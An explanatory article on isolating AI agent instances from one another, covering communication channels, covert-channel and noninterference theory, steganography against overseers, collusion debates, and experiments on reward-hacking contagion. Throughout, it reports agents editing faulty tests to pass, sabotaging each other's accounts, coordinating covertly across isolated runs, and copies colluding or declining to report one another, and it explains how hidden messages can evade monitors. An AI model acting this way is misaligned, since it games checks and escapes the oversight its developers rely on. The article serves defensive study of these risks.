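# Isolating AI Agent Instances from One Another as a Safety Measure

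## What it means to isolate instances, and what it is meant to prevent

Isolating AI agent instances means preventing running copies of an AI model from passing information to one another, directly or through anything they share. Developers and their customers now run many copies of one model at once, and for each group they have to decide whether the copies may exchange messages, write to the same files or read notes from earlier copies. The safety argument for isolation is that a fault, a stolen password or an unwanted behavior then stays with the copy that has it.

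In October 2025, three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed that developers' safeguards typically dealt with single models or agents, and that the risks of agents interacting did not yet get routine attention. Those risks became urgent in the summer of 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to the evaluation group METR (2026).

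### Agents, instances and context

A language model produces text in response to text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. An agent is a model running in a loop with software that can act on its output. The model writes its next step, the software carries it out (edits a file, runs a command, opens a web page), and the result goes back to the model as more text. This repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses this loop as the test of whether a system is an agent.

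An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context, working on its own task. The context is the text and data the instance can read while it works: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its commands, and its earlier reasoning.

Instances of the same model share weights but not experience. Suppose an online furniture company has ten coding agents working on its software, all running on the same model. Each has a separate job, such as repairing the checkout page, speeding up the search, or rewriting the login system. If the login agent spends an hour finding out that the test database rejects long passwords, that fact enters only its own context. The weights do not change, so the other nine agents do not learn it.

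An instance is also not the same as a machine. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to count individuals among language models, discusses David Chalmers's point that one conversation often runs across several servers. When a new server takes over, it reads the transcript so far and, because it has the same weights, rebuilds almost the same internal state. So putting the ten agents on ten computers does not by itself isolate them, because isolation depends on what can get into each agent's context.

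Isolation therefore affects only what agents learn from experience. A flaw in the weights is in all ten agents from the start, so separating them doesn't protect any of them from it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) attributes differences between agents to their context, surrounding software and underlying model, and reports how alike agents are when all three match. In one trial, 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) with exactly the same name. A shared branch name is trivial, but ten coding agents could also all make the same security mistake.

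### Four routes between instances

A channel is any means by which one instance's actions can change what another instance reads. This definition deliberately includes both tools that developers build for communication and things that nobody had thought of as communication.

The most obvious channel is a direct message. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, members of an agent team message one another. Anthropic's documentation also describes messages between separate sessions on one machine, on different machines, or in the cloud. The search agent could ask the login agent how to reset the test database and get an answer immediately.

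A shared scratchpad is a file, forum or record that several instances can read and write while they work. The company might give its ten agents a common task list, or a page headed "things we have learned". The agents don't have to message one another directly. An entry affects every agent that later opens the page, even if the entry is false.

Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. From then on every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues slightly overstate the case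 when they describe the belief as passing from agent to agent with no message sent, since it began with a request from one agent to another, but the agents believed in the list mostly because of the empty file.

Persistent memory consists of stored notes or records that outlast a session and go to later instances. By default, a session starts with a fresh context and loses it at the end. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains the usual remedy, a memory store that the developer can attach to later sessions and that the agent can read and write like an ordinary folder. Persistent memory does not change the model's weights. In the system that *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes, the agent's whole lasting identity is stored outside the model, and software puts the relevant parts back into the context at every call. At the furniture company, next month's login agent would begin with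 this month's lesson about long passwords, but also with any errors stored alongside it. Several sessions can also have one store open at once, and Anthropic keeps it in sync between them, so a memory store can also serve as a scratchpad.

The remaining route is a side effect in a shared environment, such as a code repository or a website. For example, the checkout agent renames a function, and the search agent's code stops working. The rename changes what the search agent reads, even though no one intended it as a message.

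Anthropic tested a harsh version of this with three instances, each on its own virtual machine. Each was told to translate the same program, on a fourth machine, into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. As they all changed the shared machine, they came into conflict, and soon they were disabling one another's accounts and running scripts that killed competing processes. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents arranged a truce by leaving apologies in files or in the notes attached to code changes, although nobody had set up the environment for communication.

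Side effects seem the hardest of these routes to close, because agents do their work through them. Claude Code can give each session a separate copy of the files, so agents don't interfere with one another until somebody merges the copies. After the merge, the agents read files that include one another's changes.

### From free exchange to full isolation

Several policies fall between letting the ten agents share everything and letting them share nothing, and products already use most of them.

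Instances in an agent team exchange information freely by messaging each other and, usually, working from a shared task list. Anthropic still labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default.

Agents may communicate over monitored channels, where people or other systems inspect the traffic. The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models* describes a design that puts an agent in a small virtual machine with a single narrow exit. A second agent checks outgoing messages for instructions, hidden content and anything else that should not leave the machine. Memory can be monitored too. Anthropic's memory stores record every change, so a person can find which session wrote a false note and restore the older version.

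A coordinator allows information to flow in one direction. According to Anthropic, a main agent in Claude Code can start subagents that each work in their own context and return a result to the agent that called them. Subagents that the main agent has named can also message each other, so the flow is one-way only if the developer keeps it that way. The coordinator can still pass information between subagents, because what one reports may appear in the instructions to the next. Memory can also be one-way. In Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that works in a company's chat channels, sessions in a private channel read the whole workspace's memory but, according to Anthropic, save only to their own store.

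Another policy is to wipe memory after each task. When the chat service claude.ai runs code, it does so in a container whose files last for one session. Anthropic presents this as a tradeoff in which little can go wrong but the agent can do less. Wiping memory cuts the link between earlier and later agents, but it doesn't isolate agents that are running at the same time.

Full isolation closes every route between agents that the developer knows of. Each agent gets its own sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud where the model's actions take effect. Separate sandboxes are not enough if all the agents can reach the same server. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, therefore lists separate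 processes, separate memory, controlled communication and controlled access to shared databases and services as parts of one measure.

For the furniture company the policies would come out roughly like this:

| Policy | Messages | Shared files during the work | Notes for later agents | The company's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free exchange | Open | Open | Open | All ten edit it |
| Monitored channels | Open, with inspection | Open, with a log | Open, with a log | All ten edit it, with review |
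| One-way flow through a coordinator | To and from the coordinator only | None, or read-only | Read-only | The coordinator merges changes |
| Memory wiped after each task | Any of the above | Any of the above | None | Finished changes remain |
| Full isolation | None | None | None | Separate copies, which people merge |

No entry in the last column is "none", because even under full isolation the agents' finished work goes into one product, and agents that start later will read it.

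### Isolation from the internet, and isolation inside the laboratory

Isolating agents from one another is different from cutting them off from the internet, and developers can do either without the other. OpenAI disables internet access for some tasks and, separately, intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation. Removing internet access closes one channel between instances but leaves internal ones, such as a codebase that ten coding agents share. Agents with internet access but no common files can still communicate through any public website that lets them post. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

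Isolation in customer products usually separates customers from one another. Anthropic, for example, describes the aim for claude.ai as protecting its own infrastructure and protecting each tenant from the others. The ten coding agents all belong to one tenant, so this kind of isolation does not separate them.

Inside a laboratory, developers isolate instances for different reasons. An evaluation is meant to measure what one agent can do, so the score isn't valid if the agent got the answer from another instance. In training, the developer grades the work of many instances and adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well, so a trick that one instance picked up from another can end up in every later copy of the model. Internal runs may also have fewer protections. OpenAI acknowledged that not all its internal evaluations had the safeguards it uses for its public products.

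### The harms that isolation is meant to prevent

Isolation is meant, among other things, to stop bad behaviour from spreading. The standard example is reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The checkout agent cannot get its code to pass a test, so it edits the test. If it records the trick on the shared page, the other nine agents can use it too, and the trick may look acceptable to them because another agent has done it. Anderson distinguishes between spread from agent to agent and spread from the environment, where many instances find the same corrupting text or file in a place they share. Closing message channels helps with the first but does little about the second unless the instances also stop sharing that place.

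Isolation is also meant to prevent agents from pooling discoveries and credentials (passwords and access keys). For example, the search agent might find an administrator's key in an old settings file, while the login agent works out how to reach the payments server. Neither can touch customers' money alone, but an agent with both pieces of information in its context could, even if no agent had set a bad example or changed its behaviour.

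Collusion is cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people they work for or of third parties. If a company has two agents review each other's code, they could agree to approve it without reading it. In *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists restricted communication protocols and control of channels among the remedies it would like people to develop. Reid and colleagues divide collusion by how it comes about. Agents may discuss a strategy openly, signal in secret, or converge by watching what the others do. Closing the message channel most directly affects open discussion.

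Finally, one corrupted instance may corrupt others. For example, an outside attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the search agent reads while looking for documentation. The instructions could then pass into a note that all ten agents load the next morning. Amazon Web Services calls shared agent memory the shortest path by which one affected session can contaminate every other, and advises customers to partition memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group. Partitioning limits the damage to whatever the search agent could reach, but it does not stop the attack on the search agent itself.

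### The main objections

The most practical objection is that isolation limits what agents can do, because agents that cannot share what they find will repeat one another's work and miss solutions that need two agents' knowledge. Isolation may also make agents harder to monitor, since people can read what agents write to each other on a permitted channel and have nothing to read once the developer closes it. Others doubt that isolation can be complete, because instances on common infrastructure share so much that a capable agent may find a way to pass information between them. Some coordination also needs no channel, because identical models in similar situations may make the same choice without communicating.

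## What theory says separation can guarantee

Computer scientists were studying separation by the early 1970s because they worried that a program might leak its users' data. Their results apply to agent instances with little change, because they concern what any program can cause another to read. The theory defines separation exactly and provides a way to measure how far a system falls short of it.

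### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives data to someone else's program. Operating systems could already keep the program away from files the customer had not offered it. Stopping it from sending the customer's data to its owner was much harder, and Lampson called this the confinement problem. A leak usually leaves no trace, whereas a program that gives wrong answers at least leaves the customer those answers as evidence.

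Some of the escape routes on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can keep the data in its own memory until the owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. Others are routes few people would think of as communication. The owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, so the amount charged can carry a little information. On a system that won't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, a program can detect whether another has the file open. A program that uses the machine heavily slows down the other programs on it, and they can detect the slowdown.

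In a storage channel, one program writes something, directly or indirectly, that another can read. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the machine and another observes the change in response times. These definitions come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of 1985. Suppose the furniture company's ten coding agents share a test server. If the login agent leaves a file there that the search agent can read, the file is a storage channel. If the login agent's heavy jobs slow the search agent's tests, that is a timing channel. Lampson used the name "covert channel" only for cases like the slow tests. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, researchers later used the term for both kinds and never quite settled where one ends and the other begins.

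According to Lampson, a program is confined if it keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. Lampson considered this rule impractical because it forbids calls to the operating system, without which a program can do almost nothing. A more workable version lets the program call others that are trustworthy or also confined, and gives the customer control over everything the program could vary, such as the bill and the load on the machine. The operating system might have to slow the program down or make pointless disk requests to hold the load to a fixed pattern. For customers who find that too expensive, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

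Most of the performance loss comes from closing timing channels. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing timing channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. In principle, each program should see only a virtual clock that advances with its own activity. Lipner was unsure that this could work, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. An agent that can fetch a web page showing the date and time has an outside source of time too.

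This is fairly good news for isolating agents, because bad behaviour that spreads by accident, like a false note on a shared page, mostly does so through storage. A timing channel carries little of use unless the sender varies its load on purpose and the receiver knows what to look for. Millen adds that the sender also has to find the sensitive data and leak it slowly without setting off alarms. Timing channels therefore matter mainly when instances deliberately work together, but they are still a real threat. Millen recalls Bob Morris answering "Yes" at a workshop when the question came up whether anyone malicious had ever tried to exploit covert channels.

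Developers who isolate agents often worry more about bad influences getting in than about secrets getting out, which was Lampson's concern. The theory covers both. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes an accounts-payable program with a malicious component hidden in it. A user with no authority over payments signals to that component through a covert channel, and the program prints cheques that it shouldn't, even though no secret has left the system.

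Gligor also points out that looking for covert channels makes no sense if programs can decide who reads their files, because a malicious program can then share information openly. An isolation scheme that lets agents set permissions on their own files has the same weakness, even if its designers have dealt carefully with timing channels.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines separation exactly. One group of users is noninterfering with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see. For example, we can compare two imagined runs of a company's whole day, where the second run repeats the first with the login agent's actions removed. The login agent does not interfere with the search agent if the search agent would see exactly the same things in both runs, for every possible day.

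The formal version treats the system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and changes state with each action. Let w be a sequence of actions, each labelled with the agent that takes it. Let see(w, v) be what agent v can see at the end of the sequence, and let w − u be the same sequence without any of agent u's actions. Then u does not interfere with v if

see(w, v) = see(w − u, v) for every possible sequence w.

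Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users isolated when noninterference holds in both directions between the group and everyone else. A system is completely isolated when every user in it is isolated. Rushby's *Proof of Separability* (1982) describes the same ideal from the user's side. As far as each user can tell, the shared system should behave like a private machine.

This property is very demanding because it must hold for "every possible sequence". A developer can watch the agents for a month, see no influence, and still not know that the property holds, because a sequence that has not yet come up might break it. Establishing it takes a proof, and proofs about real systems have their own difficulties. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the comparison has to be between probabilities, or between runs that use the same random numbers.

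Tiny influences count as well. Millen (1987) described some information as flowing between users if one can deduce anything about the other's inputs from the outputs they can observe. By this standard, information has flowed if the search agent can work out that the login agent was busy on Tuesday.

Anything one agent can change and another can observe therefore puts noninterference at risk. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) makes this precise with a theorem based on lists of the storage locations each user can alter and those each user can observe. Under a policy of complete isolation, if the lists are accurate and no user can observe a location that another can alter, then no user interferes with another. An overlap removes this guarantee, though it does not prove that anything leaks.

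It is difficult to list everything a program can read or change. Just after Millen proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied a standard security model, the kernel's designer explained that a program with access to secrets could signal to one without access by using up the disk quota. Rushby traces a weakness of the same model to its failure to count the system's own bookkeeping among the things a program could read or change.

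Agents share a lot of bookkeeping, such as usage limits, places in a queue, and free disk space. An agent that tries to create a branch and gets an error has learned that another agent already took the name. Designers can easily remove some of these covert channels. In one of Gligor's examples, programs have such a channel because they draw memory from a common pool on demand. Fixing each program's share in advance removes the channel, but memory that one program isn't using then sits idle.

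The company's code is a harder case because the agents are supposed to both read and change it. If each agent works on a separate copy, noninterference holds only until somebody merges the copies.

The agents also lose noninterference, as defined in 1982, if they report to a coordinator that can pass on what they tell it, because the login agent can then influence the search agent through the coordinator. Rushby's 1992 report builds on work by Haigh and Young to define a weaker property for such cases. For this property, the second run leaves out only the login agent's actions that the coordinator had no later chance to pass on. If the search agent still cannot tell the two runs apart, all of the login agent's influence on it went through the coordinator. Rushby notes that deciding what the coordinator should let through is a separate problem.

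All of these definitions concern influence, but two agents can behave alike without influencing each other. Suppose two perfectly isolated instances of one model each face a test they cannot pass, and both edit the test. Deleting one instance's actions would change nothing the other sees, so noninterference holds, even though both instances have produced faulty code that appears to work.

### How much a leftover channel can carry

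If a developer cannot close a channel, the next best thing is to know its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information. Capacity is usually measured in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Gligor's guide includes a method for estimating capacity based on Claude Shannon's information theory. The calculation is simplest for a noiseless channel, in which the receiver always sees exactly what the sender did.

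Let N(T) be the number of different sequences of signals that take T seconds. Choosing one of them conveys log2 N(T) bits, so the rate is that number divided by T. The capacity C is the value that the rate approaches as T grows:

C = lim (T → ∞) log2 N(T) / T

Suppose that a signal can last either one second or two, and the receiver can always tell which. Every sequence of T seconds ends either with a one-second signal, which follows a sequence of T − 1 seconds, or with a two-second signal, which follows a sequence of T − 2 seconds. Therefore

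N(T) = N(T − 1) + N(T − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. There is one possible sequence for one second, 2 for two seconds, 3 for three, 5 for four and 89 for ten. As the numbers grow, the ratio of each to the one before it approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, which is the positive solution of x² = x + 1. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible sequences by about 1.618 and adds log2(1.618), or about 0.69 bits. At that rate, a channel carries about 60,000 bits, or roughly 7.5 kilobytes, over the 86,400 seconds of a day. That is about 1,200 words of plain English, which is more than enough to explain how to cheat on a test.

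*A Guideline on Covert Channels* describes the leak rates that the US Defense Department considered tolerable in 1985. It treats more than 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information that fast. It accepts channels below one bit a second in most settings, since removing them could cost a great deal. It also recommends that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. The example would be slow enough to accept, but its rate is about seven times the threshold for auditing.

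| Rate (bits per second) | Amount in a day | Time to send a 512-bit key | Place in the 1985 guideline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.1 megabytes | 5 seconds | High above this rate |
| 1 | 10.8 kilobytes | 8.5 minutes | Acceptable below this rate in most settings |
| 0.69 | 7.5 kilobytes | 12 minutes | Acceptable, with auditing |
| 0.1 | 1.1 kilobytes | 85 minutes | Auditing above this rate |

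These limits are out of date. Millen notes that some channels in computer hardware run at thousands of bits a second and are nearly unavoidable, so 100 bits a second now looks low. But the most valuable thing on a machine may be a 512-bit encryption key, which a channel running at one bit a second can leak in under nine minutes.

For AI agents, a rate in bits may also understate the problem. Two instances of the same model start with the same knowledge, so a very short signal can refer to something they both already know. If two reviewing agents each need to learn only whether the other will approve a change without reading it, one bit each way is enough.

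Slowing the system down reduces the channel's capacity in proportion. If the two signals took ten and twenty seconds, the example channel would carry 0.069 bits a second and fall below the audit threshold, but legitimate work that depends on the same resource would slow down too. Adding noise does not necessarily close the channel. Lampson observed that, with suitable coding, information can get through reliably as long as the sender has any effect on the system, however small, though the rate may then be very low.

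### Reading messages and altering them

A developer may prefer to let agents exchange messages and have an overseer read every one. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this kind of situation as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden agrees to let them exchange messages if he can read everything in them, partly because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery. The prisoners accept because they have no other way to communicate, and then try to hide their plan in messages that look harmless, a technique called steganography.

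Simmons had a real application in mind, as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explains in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report the number of missiles but was not supposed to reveal their location, so each country had to study how the other's equipment might secretly transmit more information than the treaty allowed.

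In the standard version of the problem, the warden knows the general method of hiding messages but not the secret key that the prisoners share. Ross Anderson showed that the prisoners do not need a shared secret if the warden only reads messages without altering them and the sender knows the recipient's public key, which the recipient can publish safely. So in principle, agents that never had a chance to agree on a code in private could still communicate in secret.

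Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined how well a message can hide by treating the warden's task as a statistical test. Ordinary messages follow some probability distribution, P_C, and messages with hidden content follow another, P_S. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measures the security of the hiding by the relative entropy between the two:

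D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log2 [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. In that case the hiding is perfect, because a message with hidden content is exactly as likely to look the way it does as an innocent one, and no amount of intelligence or computing power will help the warden. Cachin showed that secure schemes exist if the ordinary messages satisfy certain conditions. Cryptographers later proved a similar result for wardens with limited computing power, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

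When the relative entropy is above zero, it still limits how well any test can detect hidden content. If it is 0.1 bits and the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, he will miss at least 2^(−0.1), or 93 per cent, of the messages with hidden content. Imperfect hiding gets riskier as the prisoners write more, because the relative entropy adds up across independent messages. Over a hundred such messages it reaches 10 bits, and the same formula guarantees the prisoners only about a 0.1 per cent chance of going unnoticed.

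An overseer who reads every message can therefore catch open discussion and clumsy hiding. If agents can hide messages well, a clean record is only weak evidence that they aren't communicating secretly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites experiments in which language models passed secrets in text that looked normal to an overseer. The overseer also needs an accurate idea of what innocent messages look like. A developer has an advantage because it can use a model's weights to calculate how likely the model was to write a given text in a given context. But even that calculation can't detect hidden messages if the hiding is perfect in Cachin's sense.

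Cachin's model assumes a warden who only reads messages, but a warden can also alter them. Ross Anderson recounts that American postal censors during the Second World War deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in the post, replaced loose stamps, and reworded telegrams. Hidden content has to depend on choices that make little difference to the open meaning. A censor who only reads has to discover which choices matter, while one who rewrites the letter can make all of them again without knowing whether it hid anything.

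According to Ross Anderson, a warden who alters the prisoners' messages blocks their hidden channel completely if he understands the communication at least as well as they do and the hidden part separates cleanly from the open part. Otherwise, he only lowers the channel's rate. For example, the warden can add as much noise to a picture as the prisoners can without spoiling it, but he doesn't know where their message is and can't overwrite all of it without ruining the picture.

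A developer could apply the same idea by having another model rewrite each message before delivery. That should work better on chatty prose than on code, where a small change can break the program. Rewriting also can't remove hidden signals carried by choices that are part of the meaning. If the checkout agent recommends one of two equally good designs, the rewritten message still has to recommend the same one. Rewriting can also harm honest messages. One wartime censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?" A developer who wanted to be certain of removing every hidden message might have to remove so much of the open one that the agents would be little better off than in isolation.

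### Would separated systems still collude?

Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems would want to use such channels. In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler argued against the view, common among AI safety researchers, that superintelligent systems set to check one another would inevitably collude, so using many would be no safer than using one.

Drexler replied that people can choose conditions that make collusion difficult. Collusion is harder when there are many systems and one defector can ruin the plan, when the systems have different histories and conflicting aims, and when they can exchange little information. It is also harder when each system makes a single decision instead of a long series, and when the systems don't share knowledge of their situation. Drexler thought much of this was good engineering anyway. Someone who wants reliable answers will use various systems to propose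 solutions and others to criticize them, and will give each one only the information it needs. Drexler claimed only that such designs exist, so an example of a design that would fail does not refute the claim.

Critics answered that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people can all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to expect people to be able to prevent it. Each system might estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and cooperate itself if the chance was high enough. Drexler objected that this argument appealed to clever entities in general and left its assumptions unstated. The critics do assume a good deal, including that the systems have something to gain together and can predict one another well. Even so, the obstacles that people can think of, including those on Drexler's list, may not be enough to stop a much better planner.

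One critic also preferred a single system that thinks only about its engineering problem, arguing that systems meant to detect one another's deceptions have to think about deception. Isolation fits this preference better than mutual checking, since an agent working alone has less reason to think about other agents.

Another critic argued that copies of one system have no reason to report one another if each takes into account that the others will choose as it does. This matters for the furniture company, whose ten agents all run on the same model. Suppose a developer shows each of two instances evidence that the other has cheated, and asks for a report. Each scores 3 if both stay quiet and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Reporting gives the higher score whatever the other instance does, so an instance that treats the other's choice as fixed will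 report. But exact copies in the same position will choose alike, so they will either both score 3 or both score 1, and an instance that reasons from this fact will stay quiet.

The copies don't have to match perfectly. If p is the probability that the other instance makes the same choice, staying quiet brings 3p on average and reporting brings p + 4(1 − p), so an instance that reasons this way does better by staying quiet whenever p is greater than two-thirds. If the copies care about the same result in the world rather than their own scores, they have no conflict to exploit. The critic knew of no way to make a model treat its own copy as a stranger.

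Drexler accepted that copies will give identical, and possibly deceptive, answers to identical questions, and that for some purposes they should count as one source. If ten copies approve a change to the checkout page, for example, the company should count that as one approval. But Drexler thought some limits work even on copies. Without communication, copies cannot carry out a plan that depends on new shared knowledge, and without a common clock they cannot act at the same moment or in a carefully timed sequence.

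Isolating copies of one model therefore meets some of Drexler's conditions and has no effect on others:

| Condition that makes collusion harder | What isolating copies of one model contributes |
| --- | --- |
| Little communication | Provides it, as far as the developer really closes the channels |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Keeps apart what instances learn at work, but not what they all learned in training |
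| No shared history | Prevents a shared working history, but leaves the shared training |
| Single decisions that others can't observe | Hides each instance's actions from the rest; single decisions also require wiping memory |
| Different aims | Nothing |
| Large numbers | Little, if the copies choose alike |
| One defector can spoil the plan | Depends on the task, and an isolated instance may see nothing to report |

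Research on human cartels supports limiting what the participants can see. Idowu and colleagues explain that collusion is easier when members of a small group deal with one another repeatedly, can observe what the others do, and can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Sealed bids make collusion harder because a cartel member can undercut its partners before they notice. In container shipping, the European Commission made companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions, so that each was less sure what the others would do. Isolation should have a similar effect on agents with different interests.

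Noninterference should also prevent some of the collusion that people describe as happening without communication. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. But the programs could read and respond to one another's prices, so each one's actions changed what the others read, which noninterference rules out.

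Sealed bids work against cartels because each member can profit by undercutting the others. Copies of one model may have no such temptation. Isolation can keep ten agents from agreeing on how to hide a flaw that one of them has just found, but it cannot keep them from all following a rule such as "never report a copy" if training has given the model that tendency. To prevent that, the developer has to change the training or use different models. Models from different makers may also be more alike than they seem because, as one of Drexler's critics pointed out, they learn from much of the same text.

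Isolation can at least make deception easier to detect. Drexler suggested saving a system's state and running it repeatedly from that point in varied circumstances to find out when it deceives. If the instances could share information, they might work out which situations were tests, whereas an isolated instance has to guess from its own context.

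## Experiments in which agents see one another's work

How much isolation protects depends on how readily agents pick up bad behaviour from one another, which only experiments can measure. The most direct evidence is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments from Harvard Business School in which coding agents either could or could not see a teammate cheat. Vaid preregistered every experiment, recording its design, main outcome and analysis before running it. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. About four-fifths ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid's figures below are for that model unless another is named.

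### A test that honest code cannot pass

Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. In a simplified example, the task would be to write a function that adds two numbers, and one test would expect 2 + 3 to equal 6. Correct code returns 5 and fails that test. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent therefore either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test.

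Each agent worked on a private copy of the task. Agents in teams could also open a shared file containing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so honest work was always rejected and almost every accepted submission was a cheat.

Some experiments used live agents as teammates. In most, Vaid planted a record containing a cheat and varied one feature of the record between groups, such as the label. This separates the effect of seeing the cheat from the effect of seeing that it had succeeded.

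When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated once the record included a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, while 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work.

However, 33% of the agents in live teams had cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

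Comparing 7% with 94% overstates what isolation would achieve, because the two groups had different instructions. In another experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. With gpt-4.1 the share rose from 9% to 86%, and with gpt-5.6-terra it went from 17% to 58%. These effects are still very large, but nearly half of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated without seeing any other agent do it, and a developer could prevent most of that cheating by deleting a sentence.

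| What gpt-5.6-luna agents had seen | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The last row comes from an experiment in which another AI agent read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. When Vaid planted a "rejected" label, most agents copied the cheat anyway. Catching a cheat therefore doesn't reliably stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it. Vaid didn't test whether deleting it would help.

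Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The accepted label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows agents how to cheat, since a cheat is the only code in view that passes. The figure of 64% without any label suggests that having a method to copy explains much of the effect. In one comparison, agents were also more likely to copy a cheat by a real agent (48 of 84 cases) than one by the experimenters (11 of 84), so studies that rely on researchers' own examples may understate contagion.

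### Networks and new tasks

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. When those honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

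Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons with planted records, because Vaid chose which agents were next to the planted cheater but not which were next to later cheaters. The agents worked on two programming problems, and cheating spread on only one of them. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

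Seeing even honest work could lead agents to cheat. In teams where six honest agents had submitted code that failed the faulty test, 14% of the agents who saw that code cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. They may have inferred that honest code would not pass the test.

The influence can carry over to new tasks. Agents solved two problems in one conversation, the second with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over seems to depend on the agent still having the earlier conversation in its context, although notes and memory stores can still do harm if someone poisons them.

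### A model of 100 agents

Contagion matters even if very few agents would cheat on their own. Suppose a developer runs 100 agents, and each independently has a 1% chance of finding a cheat. If the agents are isolated, one cheats on average.

Now suppose that all 100 can see one another's work, and that an agent who hasn't found the cheat copies it with probability 94% if anyone else has. For any one agent, the chance that at least one of the other 99 finds it is 1 − 0.99^99, or about 63%. On average one agent finds the cheat and 99 do not, so the expected number of cheaters is

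1 + 99 × 0.63 × 0.94 ≈ 60.

This average combines two very different outcomes. There is a 37% chance that nobody finds the cheat, in which case nobody cheats, with or without sharing. If someone does find it, about 94 of the 100 cheat when they share. In this model, sharing spreads the cheat but doesn't make a first cheat any more likely.

The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Chance of finding the cheat | Chance of copying it | Cheaters in isolation | Cheaters with sharing |
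| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 94% | 1 | 60 |
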